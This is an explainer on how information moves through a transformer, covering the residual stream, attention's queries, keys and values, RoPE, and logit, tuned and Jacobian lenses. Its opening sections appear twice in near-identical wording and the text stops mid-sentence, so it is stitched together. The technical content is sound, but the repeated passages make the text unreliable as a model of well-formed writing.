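# How information moves through a transformer: the residual stream and the key-value stream

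## What are the two streams in a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and computes an output for each position in it. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, are now based on it. The original model had two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Many language models keep only the decoder, so they are called decoder-only models. Their one task is to estimate which piece of text comes next.

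Information can move through a transformer in two directions: up, from one stage of processing to the next at the same place in the text, and across, from an earlier place in the text to a later one. Researchers call the upward route the residual stream. The sideways route has no settled name, and "key-value stream" is one of several in use. People have drawn fairly strong conclusions from this picture about how much a model can carry forward and whether it can access its own earlier internal states, but judging those conclusions requires some knowledge of the model's parts.

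### One sentence, step by step

*information flow in transformers*, nostalgebraist's explainer for non-specialists, uses the example sentence "Fido is a dog". A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the four words is one token. Then "Fido" is at position 1, "is" at position 2, "a" at position 3 and "dog" at position 4.

The first operation is the embedding, a lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers* uses the sizes of GPT-3, which has about 50,000 vocabulary entries and 12,288 numbers per vector. The length of the vector is the model's hidden dimension, written d, and it stays the same throughout the model. The table gives "a" the same row wherever it occurs, so the model needs another way to register word order. The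 2017 design added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to the vectors just after the embedding; newer models often build relative distance into the attention step instead.

The four vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has its own learned weights, but all have the same structure, an attention step followed by an MLP step.

Attention lets the model use information from other positions. In nostalgebraist's example, the model should predict "dog" at position 3, but the token there is "a", which almost anything can follow. The name two places back makes "dog" likely, and attention brings that information to position 3. Every position produces a query, a key and a value from its current vector. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the second position's value the first receives. A layer does this many times in parallel,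 in units called attention heads (96 per layer in GPT-3, each working with vectors of only 128 numbers), and then adds the results of all the heads to the vector at the position that produced the query.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step processes each position's vector separately, without reading the vectors at other positions. It consists of simple units called neurons. Each layer of GPT-3 has 49,152 of them, four times as many as there are numbers in each vector. A neuron computes a single number from the vector, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, and uses the result to scale its own output vector. The layer sums these output vectors and adds the sum to the position's vector.

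After the last layer, the unembedding converts a vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each vocabulary token has its own vector here too, and the model computes the token's score by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the 50,000 scores into probabilities. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the text so far is "Fido is a" and the software draws "dog" at position 3, then "dog" becomes the token at position 4 and the procedure runs again for that position.

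### Attention looks only backwards

Attention at position 3 can draw on positions 1, 2 and 3, but not on position 4, even when the user has already typed the whole sentence. This restriction holds in every layer, so the vectors at a position depend only on the tokens up to and including that position. In a sentence that begins "The bank of the river", nothing computed at "bank" can take "river" into account, so the model can only work out which kind of bank it is at "river" or later.

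Attention is also the only step through which positions affect one another within a pass through the model. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, uses this fact to cut off the flow of information from image to question by blocking only the attention between them. A transformer without attention would treat each token alone. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a model with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. Such a model can learn at most which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so it could not use an earlier "Fido" to predict "dog" after "a".

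### The model as a grid

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each cell holds one vector of d numbers. The vector at position j after layer l is x(l, j), the embedding is x(0, j), and the last layer is L.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal prediction | is | a | dog | full stop |
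| After layer L | x(L, 1) | x(L, 2) | x(L, 3) | x(L, 4) |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| After layer 2 | x(2, 1) | x(2, 2) | x(2, 3) | x(2, 4) |
| After layer 1 | x(1, 1) | x(1, 2) | x(1, 3) | x(1, 4) |
| Embedding | x(0, 1) | x(0, 2) | x(0, 3) | x(0, 4) |
| Token | Fido | is | a | dog |

One layer takes the model up one row, in two additions:

m(l, j) = x(l − 1, j) + attention( x(l − 1, 1), …, x(l − 1, j) )

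x(l, j) = m(l, j) + MLP( m(l, j) )

Here m(l, j) is the vector halfway through the layer. (Real models also rescale the vector before each step, but these formulas leave that out, as most explanations do.) The first formula, for attention, uses vectors from several positions, while the second, for the MLP, uses a vector from only one. For example, the model computes x(2, 3) from x(1, 1), x(1, 2) and x(1, 3). It does not need x(2, 1) or x(2, 2), the cells to the left in the same row, or anything in column 4.

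The residual stream at position j is column j, read from bottom to top: x(0, j), x(1, j) and so on up to x(L, j). Each vector after the first is the one below it plus whatever the layer added. "Residual" is the usual term for networks in which each stage computes a change and adds it to its input instead of replacing the input.

The key-value stream runs across the rows. At layer l, every position j turns its incoming vector x(l − 1, j) into keys and values, one of each per head in the standard design, which later positions can read at that layer. Each layer has its own set, so a head in layer 2 can read only the layer 2 keys and values. "Fido", at position 1, therefore has separate keys and values at each layer, computed from the residual stream entering that layer at its position.

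*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives a small example of both movements. A good model continues the words "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball". An attention head carries "Michael" from the first position to the second. There the MLP steps combine it with "Jordan", identify the athlete, and add the fact, stored in the weights, that he plays basketball. A second head, in a higher layer, carries this fact to "plays", where the model makes its prediction. The example simplifies what a real model does, but it shows how the two movements alternate. Information moves up through some layers, across to a later position, up again, and across again.

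Text generation adds one token at a time, and under the backward-looking rule no later token can affect an earlier position, so the keys and values at old positions never change. Software therefore stores them in the KV cache and computes only the new column. Without the cache, as nostalgebraist notes, the model would have to run again on the entire text so far for each new token, with the same result but far more computation. With GPT-3's sizes, each new token adds one key and one value, each of 128 numbers, for each of 96 heads in each of 96 layers, or about 2.4 million numbers in total. The sideways route exists without the cache, although people sometimes call the route itself the "KV cache". During training, when the model processes complete texts in one go, later positions read the keys and values of earlier ones in the same way.

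### Where the picture and its names come from

The streams are a way of describing parts the transformer already has. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, compares the conventional diagram, a stack of blocks with a bypass around each, with the residual-stream diagram and points out that the wiring is identical. The residual-stream diagram just draws the bypasses as the main line.

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave the vertical line its present name, the "residual stream". They were trying to reverse-engineer small transformers and wanted a description that separated the parts cleanly. Others had been calling the vectors in the stack "embeddings". Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream", partly to stress that layers add to the vector, and partly because they believed that the vector at a position often holds information about other tokens,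 which the word "embedding" tends to obscure. They credited the underlying construction to older networks from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, including highway networks. They didn't name the horizontal direction, but they described attention heads as moving information from the residual stream of one token to that of another.

The explainer by nostalgebraist compares the horizontal direction to computer memory. The model is a program that runs once per token and uses a series of memory blocks, around 10 for a small transformer and 100 or more for a very large one. Each block has one cell per position. The program must visit every block exactly once, in order. At each one, it must write to the cell for its own position and then read from all the cells up to and including that one. Each block represents the keys and values of one layer. This image is less vivid than a stream, but I suspect it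 is closer to what an engineer sees, since the hardware does store blocks like these during generation.

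## What are the two streams in a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items and computes an output for each position in the sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, are now based on it. The translation model had an encoder and a decoder. Many language models, called decoder-only models, keep only the decoder, and their one task is to estimate which piece of text comes next.

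Information can move through a transformer in two directions. It moves up, from one stage of processing to the next at the same position in the text, and across, from earlier positions to later ones. Researchers call the upward route the residual stream. The sideways route has no settled name, and "key-value stream" is one of several in use. People have drawn fairly strong conclusions from this picture about how much a model can carry forward and whether it can access its own earlier internal states.

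### One sentence, step by step

The explainer *information flow in transformers*, written for non-specialists by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, uses the example sentence "Fido is a dog". The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each of the four words is one token, "Fido" is at position 1, "is" at position 2, "a" at position 3 and "dog" at position 4.

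The first operation is the embedding, a lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers* uses the sizes of GPT-3, which has about 50,000 vocabulary entries and 12,288 numbers per vector. The vector's length is called the hidden dimension, written d, and stays the same throughout the model. The table gives "a" the same row wherever it occurs, so the model needs another way to represent word order. The 2017 design added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to the vectors just after the embedding, while newer models often build relative distance into the attention step instead.

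The four vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer consists of an attention step followed by an MLP step and has its own learned weights.

Attention moves information between positions. In the Fido sentence, the model should predict "dog" at position 3, but the token there is "a", which almost anything can follow. The name two places back makes "dog" likely, and attention brings that information to position 3. Every position produces a query, a key and a value from its current vector. The match between the query at one position and the key at another determines how much of the second position's value the first receives. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and then adds the results of all the heads to the vector at the receiving position. GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer, each working with vectors of only 128 numbers.

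The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) step works on each position separately, without direct access to the vectors at other positions. It consists of simple units called neurons. Each GPT-3 layer has 49,152 of them, four times the number of entries in each vector. Each neuron computes a number from the position's vector, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, and uses the result to scale its own output vector. The layer then adds all the scaled output vectors to the position's vector.

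After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own vector here too, and the model computes the token's score by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the 50,000 scores into probabilities. The software then samples one token at random according to those probabilities. If the text so far is "Fido is a" and the software draws "dog" at position 3, "dog" becomes the token at position 4 and the procedure runs again for that position.

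### Attention looks only backwards

Attention at position 3 can draw on positions 1, 2 and 3, but not on position 4, even when the user has already typed the whole sentence. This restriction holds in every layer, so the vectors at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The vectors at "Fido" are the same whether the text continues "is a dog" or "is a cat". In a sentence that begins "The bank of the river", the vectors at "bank" cannot reflect "river", so the model has to work out which kind of bank is meant at a later position.

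Attention is also the only step in which one position affects another within a pass through the model. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, relies on this fact. The researchers stop information from flowing from the image to the question by blocking the attention between them. A transformer without attention would process each token separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) consider a model with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. At best, it can learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It could not use an earlier "Fido" to predict "dog" after "a".

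### The model as a grid

We can draw a transformer's computation as a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each cell holds one vector of d numbers. We write x(l, j) for the vector at position j after layer l, where x(0, j) is the embedding and L is the last layer.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal prediction | is | a | dog | full stop |
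| After layer L | x(L, 1) | x(L, 2) | x(L, 3) | x(L, 4) |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| After layer 2 | x(2, 1) | x(2, 2) | x(2, 3) | x(2, 4) |
| After layer 1 | x(1, 1) | x(1, 2) | x(1, 3) | x(1, 4) |
| Embedding | x(0, 1) | x(0, 2) | x(0, 3) | x(0, 4) |
| Token | Fido | is | a | dog |

One layer takes the model up one row, in two additions:

m(l, j) = x(l − 1, j) + attention( x(l − 1, 1), …, x(l − 1, j) )

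x(l, j) = m(l, j) + MLP( m(l, j) )

Here m(l, j) is the vector halfway through the layer. Real models also rescale the vector before each step, which these formulas leave out. Attention, in the first line, uses vectors from several positions, while the MLP, in the second, uses only one. Computing x(2, 3), for example, requires x(1, 1), x(1, 2) and x(1, 3). It does not require x(2, 1) or x(2, 2), the cells to the left in the same row, or anything in column 4.

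The residual stream at position j is column j from bottom to top: x(0, j), x(1, j), ..., x(L, j). Each vector after the first is the one below it plus whatever the layer added. Networks are usually called "residual" when each stage computes a change to its input and adds that change to the input instead of replacing it.

The key-value stream runs across the rows. At layer l, every position j turns its incoming vector x(l − 1, j) into keys and values, one of each per head in the standard design, which later positions can read at that layer. Each layer has its own set, so a head in layer 2 can read only the layer 2 keys and values. There is therefore a separate record for "Fido" at each layer, made from the residual stream at position 1 as it enters that layer.

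In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give a small example of both movements. A good model continues the words "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball". An attention head carries the information "Michael" from the first position to the second, where the MLP steps combine it with "Jordan", identify the athlete, and add from the weights the fact that he plays basketball. A second head, in a higher layer, carries this fact to "plays", where the model must make its prediction. A real model's computation is messier, but the example shows how the two movements alternate.

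Text generation adds one token at a time, and under the backward-looking rule no later token can affect an earlier position, so the keys and values at old positions never change. Software therefore stores them in the KV cache and computes only the new column. Without the cache, as nostalgebraist notes, the model would have to run again on the entire text so far for each new token. With GPT-3's sizes, each new token adds one key and one value of 128 numbers each for each of 96 heads in each of 96 layers, or about 2.4 million numbers in total. The sideways route exists without the cache, although people sometimes call the route itself the "KV cache". During training, when the model processes complete texts in one go, later positions read the keys and values of earlier ones in the same way.

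### Where the picture and its names come from

Describing a transformer in terms of streams doesn't add any parts to it. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, compares the residual-stream diagram with the conventional one, which shows a stack of blocks with a bypass around each. It points out that both show the same architecture, and that the residual-stream diagram only redraws the bypasses as the main line.

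The name "residual stream" for the vertical line comes from Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who wanted to reverse-engineer small transformers and needed a description that let them analyze each part separately. Others often called the vectors in the stack "embeddings". The team preferred their own term partly to stress that layers add to the vector, and partly because they believed the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens, which the word "embedding" tends to hide. They also described attention heads as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's, but they didn't give this horizontal direction a matching name.

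The explainer by nostalgebraist compares the horizontal direction to computer memory. In this image, the model is a program that runs once per token and uses a series of memory blocks, around 10 for a small transformer and 100 or more for a very large one. Each block holds the keys and values for one layer, with one cell per position. The program must visit every block exactly once, in order. At each block, it must write to the cell for its own position and then read from all the cells up to and including that one. This image is less vivid than a stream but probably closer to what an engineer sees, since such blocks are stored in the hardware's memory during generation.

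In a 2025 post on X, Janus, another pseudonymous writer, whose essay *Simulators* appeared in 2022, described the two directions as a pair of "information highways". Janus concluded from this picture that the hidden dimension is the bottleneck of both streams, and that nothing in the architecture prevents a model from introspecting on its earlier internal states. Posts on X have no titles, which is presumably why papers cite this one under different names. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) lists it as "How information flows through transformers", while Beckmann and Butlin list it as "KV streams".

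Beckmann and Butlin, philosophers of AI, ask what in a language model, if anything, could count as a single mind over the course of a conversation, so the horizontal connections matter a good deal to their case. They adopt the two highways but call the key-value stream "attention streams", one per attention head, because, they argue, "KV" covers only what the cache holds and leaves out the query, which retrieval requires. The query does matter, since the same stored values can yield quite different results for different queries. But it comes from the position retrieving the information, while the earlier position contributes only keys and values. "Key-value stream" is therefore the more exact label for questions about what an earlier position can send forward.

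Beckmann and Butlin also caution that the two streams differ in kind. The residual stream at a position is a single vector that each layer updates in turn. No such vector passes from position to position. Within a layer, position 3 reads position 1 directly, without going through position 2, so the horizontal "stream" is really a very large bundle of point-to-point links. For Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, they count 64,000 links into token 101 (8 heads, 80 layers, 100 earlier positions), each with a signal of 128 numbers. These are the signals available to token 101, but each attention head forms one weighted sum of the values at all the positions it reads, which reduces a hundred signals of 128 numbers to a single vector of 128 numbers.

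## How does the residual stream carry information from layer to layer?

The earlier formulas for a layer left out the rescaling step. With that step included, most current models update the vector at each position like this:

x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(norm(x))

Here x is the residual stream at one position, and the arrow means that the right-hand side becomes the new x. The function norm makes a rescaled copy of x. Only this copy enters the attention or MLP step, and the layer adds the result to the original x. (Attention also uses the rescaled vectors of earlier positions.) Engineers call this arrangement "pre-norm", and in it the layers change the residual stream only by adding to it. Early transformers normalized after each addition instead, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, so they rescaled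 the residual stream itself.

It follows that the last vector is a plain sum. If a(l, j) is what attention adds at layer l and f(l, j) is what the MLP adds, then

x(L, j) = x(0, j) + a(1, j) + f(1, j) + … + a(L, j) + f(L, j)

Each attention term is a sum over heads, so in a model of GPT-3's size the final vector is the sum of 9,313 vectors: one embedding, 9,216 head outputs and 96 MLP outputs. The unembedding is linear, so researchers can split the score of a token such as "dog" into one contribution from each of these vectors, provided they treat the final rescaling as a fixed factor. But the contributions are not independent. Every part computes its output from the sum so far, so removing an early term also changes many later ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) starts from the same sum and stresses that the parts of a transformer have no other channel to pass information between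 them.

### Reading, writing and interference

A part of the model reads from the stream through a linear map, multiplying the stream's vector x by a matrix of learned weights. In the simplest case the matrix has one row, r, and the result is the dot product r · x, which measures how far x extends in the direction r. The unembedding scores tokens with the same operation. The part writes by adding some multiple of a fixed direction to x. An MLP neuron has one direction for reading and one for writing.

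Suppose one part writes 3u and another writes 2w, where u and w are directions of length one. The stream now holds x = 3u + 2w. A later part that reads along u gets

u · x = 3(u · u) + 2(u · w) = 3 + 2(u · w)

If u and w are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the part reads exactly 3. If their dot product is 0.1, the part reads 3.2, and the 0.2 that came from the other message can't be identified from that number alone.

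Perpendicular directions therefore work as separate channels within one vector. The same holds for subspaces, which consist of several directions and all their combinations. A GPT-3 head writes to a subspace of at most 128 dimensions out of 12,288, or about 1 percent, so two heads can easily write to the same stream without affecting each other. Elhage and colleagues also found that in wide models the embedding and unembedding mostly use a fairly small share of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for messages between layers. (How many messages fit before the small overlaps add up is a separate question.)

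A message in one of these channels is generally a direction in the space, and it doesn't have to line up with an individual entry of the vector. If you rotated the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave the same. Entry number 500, for example, therefore generally has no particular meaning.

Dot products also show which distant layers are connected. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 writes along s and a neuron in layer 40 reads along r. For each unit the first neuron writes, the second neuron's input changes by r · s, apart from the rescaling, as if a weight of that size connected them directly. Elhage and colleagues call these "virtual weights". The virtual weights between two whole layers are the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix. Two MLPs of GPT-3's size have about 2.4 billion virtual weights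 between them, none of which the model stores. A virtual weight near zero rules out only a direct connection, since a layer in between can still read what the first neuron wrote and write it again in another direction.

### How messages last, and how they fade

The message 3u stays in a transformer's residual stream without any further work, whereas a network that replaced its vector at every layer would have to copy 3u forward each time. To remove the message, a later part has to read along u and write the same amount back with the opposite sign. If u and w overlap by 0.1, that part reads 3.2 and writes −3.2u. A reader along u then gets zero, but the deletion also slightly damages the other message, so a reader along w gets 1.98 instead of 2.

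Elhage and colleagues found hints that trained models delete information from the residual stream. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and some attention heads attend mainly to their own position and write roughly the negative of the information there. The team called this possible "memory management", but cautioned that these neurons and heads may delete information only under certain conditions.

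Messages can also fade without being deleted, because of normalization. The original version, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of the d numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Before the gain and offset are applied, every vector has the same length, √d, or about 111 in GPT-3. Subtracting the mean also removes the direction in which all entries are equal, so no later layer could read a message written purely along it. Llama 2 and many other models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and only rescales.

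Dividing a vector by a single number preserves the proportions within it, so 3u and 2w stay in a ratio of 3 to 2. This is why most analyses absorb normalization into the neighboring weights and then ignore it. But the divisor changes with depth, because the stream's length grows exponentially from layer to layer, according to a 2023 finding by Heimersheim and Turner that Ferrando and colleagues cite. If the length grew by 5 percent per layer, the vector would be about ten times as long after 48 layers. If all the additions were perpendicular to u, the stream would still contain 3u, but after rescaling, the component a later layer reads along u would be only about a tenth of what it was at the start.

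A late layer can make up for this with larger reading weights, so growth alone does not erase the old message. But larger weights also amplify interference from newer and longer messages, few of which are exactly perpendicular to u. An old message therefore probably becomes harder to read with depth unless some layer refreshes it.

### Communication channel or running draft?

Elhage and colleagues think of the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries whatever later parts of the model need. Others, including Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe it as a hidden prediction of the next token that each layer updates slightly. If the second view is right, a vector from the middle of the model should already decode to plausible next tokens, which the channel view doesn't imply.

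The main evidence for a draft comes from the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding to a vector from an intermediate layer, as though it came from the last layer. In the sum above, this sets the later layers' additions to zero. Belrose and colleagues recount that in GPT-2 the decoded distributions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) reports one of the larger steps. When GPT-2 processed "The capital of Japan is the city of", the decoded probability of "Tokyo" rose from under 1 percent to 25 percent across a single attention step. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) cites earlier observations that the last layers often barely change the stream, which would mean that the draft is finished early. The vector can still grow exponentially in length,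 because an addition that points the same way as the existing vector makes it longer without changing what it decodes to.

The lens works much better on the whole stream than on single messages. Katz and Belinkov also gave GPT-2 small the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it correctly continues with "Mary". Layer 10's attention output, decoded alone, ranked "John" first and gave "Mary" a probability of about 2 percent. The sum of that output and the stream, decoded the same way, gave "Mary" almost 93 percent.

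Belrose and colleagues got no plausible predictions from the logit lens on BLOOM, GPT-Neo or OPT 125M. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Even where the lens produced sensible words, it systematically gave some of them too much probability. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, by a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. By the same measure, the gap between a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

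Belrose and colleagues identified two causes. The later layers' additions do not average to zero, so leaving them out gives the unembedding an unusual input. The directions the model uses also drift from layer to layer, so the unembedding does not quite fit the earlier vectors. Their tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix A and an offset b for each layer and decoding Ax + b, where x is the layer's vector. They trained A and b to match the model's final prediction. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output much better, and its predictions usually converged smoothly.

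A decoder trained to guess the output may do so from clues that the model doesn't use, so this evidence may not be strong support for the draft view. The untrained logit lens has a related weakness. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never rank first at all. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore combines logit-lens readings with interventions, in which the researchers change the vector and check whether the model's behavior changes too. Belrose and colleagues ran similar tests and found that the directions that most influenced the tuned lens also tended to be important in the model.

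### What better decoders found

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a decoder based on cause and effect, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a tiny change to the vector at one layer and position would shift the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. The researchers average this matrix over many positions and 1,000 texts, multiply the intermediate vector by the average, and decode the result as usual. The logit lens is the special case in which the matrix leaves the vector unchanged, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes. The Jacobian lens's output lists words that the vector tends to make the model produce now or later, so *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against treating it as a forecast of the next token.

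Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic and tested the method mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly" while silently calculating 3² − 2. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". It switched to "edly", the next piece of text, only in the last few layers. The logit lens also showed "nine" and "seven", but less reliably in earlier layers. Neither number was in the input or about to appear in the output, so in many layers the stream at this position carried results that were not predictions of the next token.

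On a question that the model answered using Mars as an intermediate step, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the layers. Results from the first third of the layers are stronger evidence against the draft view. Almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from its fixed offset b, which is the same for every text. Its output therefore mostly reflected what the model tends to predict in general, and gave little evidence of a draft about the particular text.

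The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token through most of the network. But on questions with an intermediate step, removing its direction for the intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction for that concept. In another experiment, the model had silently chosen a sport and was about to name soccer. When the team swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

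The draft view therefore seems about right for the last few layers, where all three lenses give the same next token, but too narrow for the middle ones. The first third of the layers remains unclear because the Jacobian lens shows mostly noise there. Those layers may hold no content of this kind, or the lens may be unable to detect it.

The Jacobian lens has its own limitations. It can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that it favors "coherent" directions, roughly those along which a small change grows consistently. A message whose effect varies a lot with context may largely cancel out in the average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tries to reduce this problem by sorting the vectors at each layer into eight clusters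 and averaging separately within each.

The lens misses much of the stream. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from the few dozen lens directions active at a time, these directions accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance. Most of the features they found outside those directions concerned syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

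## What do queries, keys and values each do when one token reads from another?

In the middle layers, the residual stream at a position can hold results that the model is not about to write, like the "nine" and "seven" in the Jacobian lens experiment. A later position can use such a result only if an attention head brings it there. Each head has four learned weight matrices, three that read from the residual stream and one that writes to it.

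### One head from start to finish

Take a single head in a single layer, and let x(i) be the rescaled copy of the residual stream that enters the attention step at position i. At every position the head computes three vectors:

q(i) = W_Q x(i)

k(i) = W_K x(i)

v(i) = W_V x(i)

These are the query, the key and the value. In GPT-3, each of the three matrices turns 12,288 numbers into 128. The smaller number is the head dimension, written h below. No information has moved between positions yet, because each vector comes from the residual stream at its own position.

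Now let position i be the reader. The head takes the dot product of the reader's query with the key at every position j from 1 to i, and divides by the square root of the head dimension:

score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √h

The division keeps the scores in a usable range. If the entries of queries and keys varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a dot product of 128 terms would have a standard deviation of about 11. With scores that far apart, the next step would put nearly all the weight on one position. Small changes to the queries and keys would then have almost no effect, which would make training difficult.

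Softmax, the function that also produces the model's final probabilities, turns the scores into attention weights:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [exp(score(i, 1)) + … + exp(score(i, i))]

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head uses them to average the values, and then applies its output matrix:

r(i) = weight(i, 1) v(1) + … + weight(i, i) v(i)

output(i) = W_O r(i)

In GPT-3, W_O turns the 128 numbers of r(i) back into 12,288, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream at position i. Software usually joins the r vectors of all the heads end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this gives exactly the same result as multiplying each head's r vector by its own W_O and adding up the results, so the heads don't interact at this step.

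Suppose the reader is at position 3 in "Fido is a", the head dimension is 2, and the scaled scores are 2, 0 and 1.

| Position | Scaled score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "Fido" | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.665, 0) |
| 2, "is" | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.090) |
| 3, "a" | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (1, 1) | (0.245, 0.245) |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | (0.910, 0.335) |

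The head's result is r(3) = (0.910, 0.335). The output matrix has one column for each of these two numbers, and each column is a direction in the residual stream. If the columns are o₁ and o₂, the head adds 0.910 o₁ + 0.335 o₂ to the stream at "a".

Only the gaps between scores matter, so scores of 7, 5 and 6 would give the same weights. Each extra point multiplies a position's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. Adding tokens also reduces the weight on each existing one. If the text had another hundred tokens before "a", all with a score of 0, the weight on "Fido" would fall from 0.665 to 0.067, even though its key and the reader's query had not changed.

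Because the weights sum to 1, the head has to read something even when no earlier token is relevant. Elhage and colleagues found that heads sometimes default to certain tokens in this situation, and that the values there are small. A token with a high weight can therefore contribute very little. If the value at "Fido" were (0.01, 0), the weight on "Fido" would still be 0.665, but it would add less than 0.007 to the result. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of the value vector when they plot what a head reads.

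Some newer models explicitly allow a head's attention weights to total less than 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an extra learned term in the denominator of the softmax, one per head, with no value attached. If this term had a score of 3 in the Fido example, the three weights would shrink to 0.237, 0.032 and 0.087, a total of about 0.36, and the head would add only about a third as much to the stream.

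### Position enters the query and the key

The formulas above would give "Fido" the same score wherever it appeared, unless the residual stream contained its position. Most current models add position when computing the score, using rotary position embedding (RoPE), which *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes as the predominant method.

RoPE treats the entries of a query or key as pairs, and each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose one pair turns by 30 degrees per position, and that a query and a key both have (1, 0) in that pair before rotation. With the query at position 3 and the key at position 1, the rotations are 90 and 30 degrees, so the two are 60 degrees apart and the pair contributes cos 60° = 0.5 to the dot product. At positions 103 and 101 the rotations are much larger, but the difference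 is still 60 degrees and the contribution is still 0.5. The score depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they stand in the text:

score(i, j) = q(i) · R(j − i) k(j) / √h

Here R(j − i) is the rotation for the distance between the two positions. The pairs of coordinates turn at different speeds. Fast pairs separate neighboring positions well but complete a full turn within a short distance, while slow pairs can distinguish longer distances.

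Standard RoPE does not rotate the values. If the reader gives "Fido" a weight of 0.665, it receives 0.665 times the same vector whether "Fido" is two tokens back or two hundred. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) calls this part of attention "position-blind". Values can still contain information about order. The 2017 design adds its position pattern to the embedding, where W_V can pick it up. In a rotary model, an earlier layer may have written information about the neighboring tokens into the stream, and a value can include that.

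García-Castellanos and colleagues also tried rotating the values. Their method rotates each value according to its own position before the averaging, then rotates the result back according to the reading token's position, so that what a token contributes depends on its distance from the reading token. They trained GPT-2-style models of 124 and 354 million parameters with and without this change. In the larger model, the average score on a set of language tasks rose from 0.166 to 0.186. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, fell from 15.64 to 15.52 at the length of text used in training. The gap was much wider on longer texts, where both versions did badly without a further adjustment. Leaving position out of the values therefore seems to be a convention that slightly hurts performance, at least in small models.

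*DeepSeek-V4* uses the same operation for a different reason. A single vector serves as both key and value, so rotating the key also rotates the value. The model rotates each head's result backwards by the reader's position, so that each value's remaining rotation depends only on its token's distance from the reader.

### Where to read and what to move

The four matrices work in pairs. Substituting the definitions of q and k into the score gives (leaving out the rotation and the division by √h)

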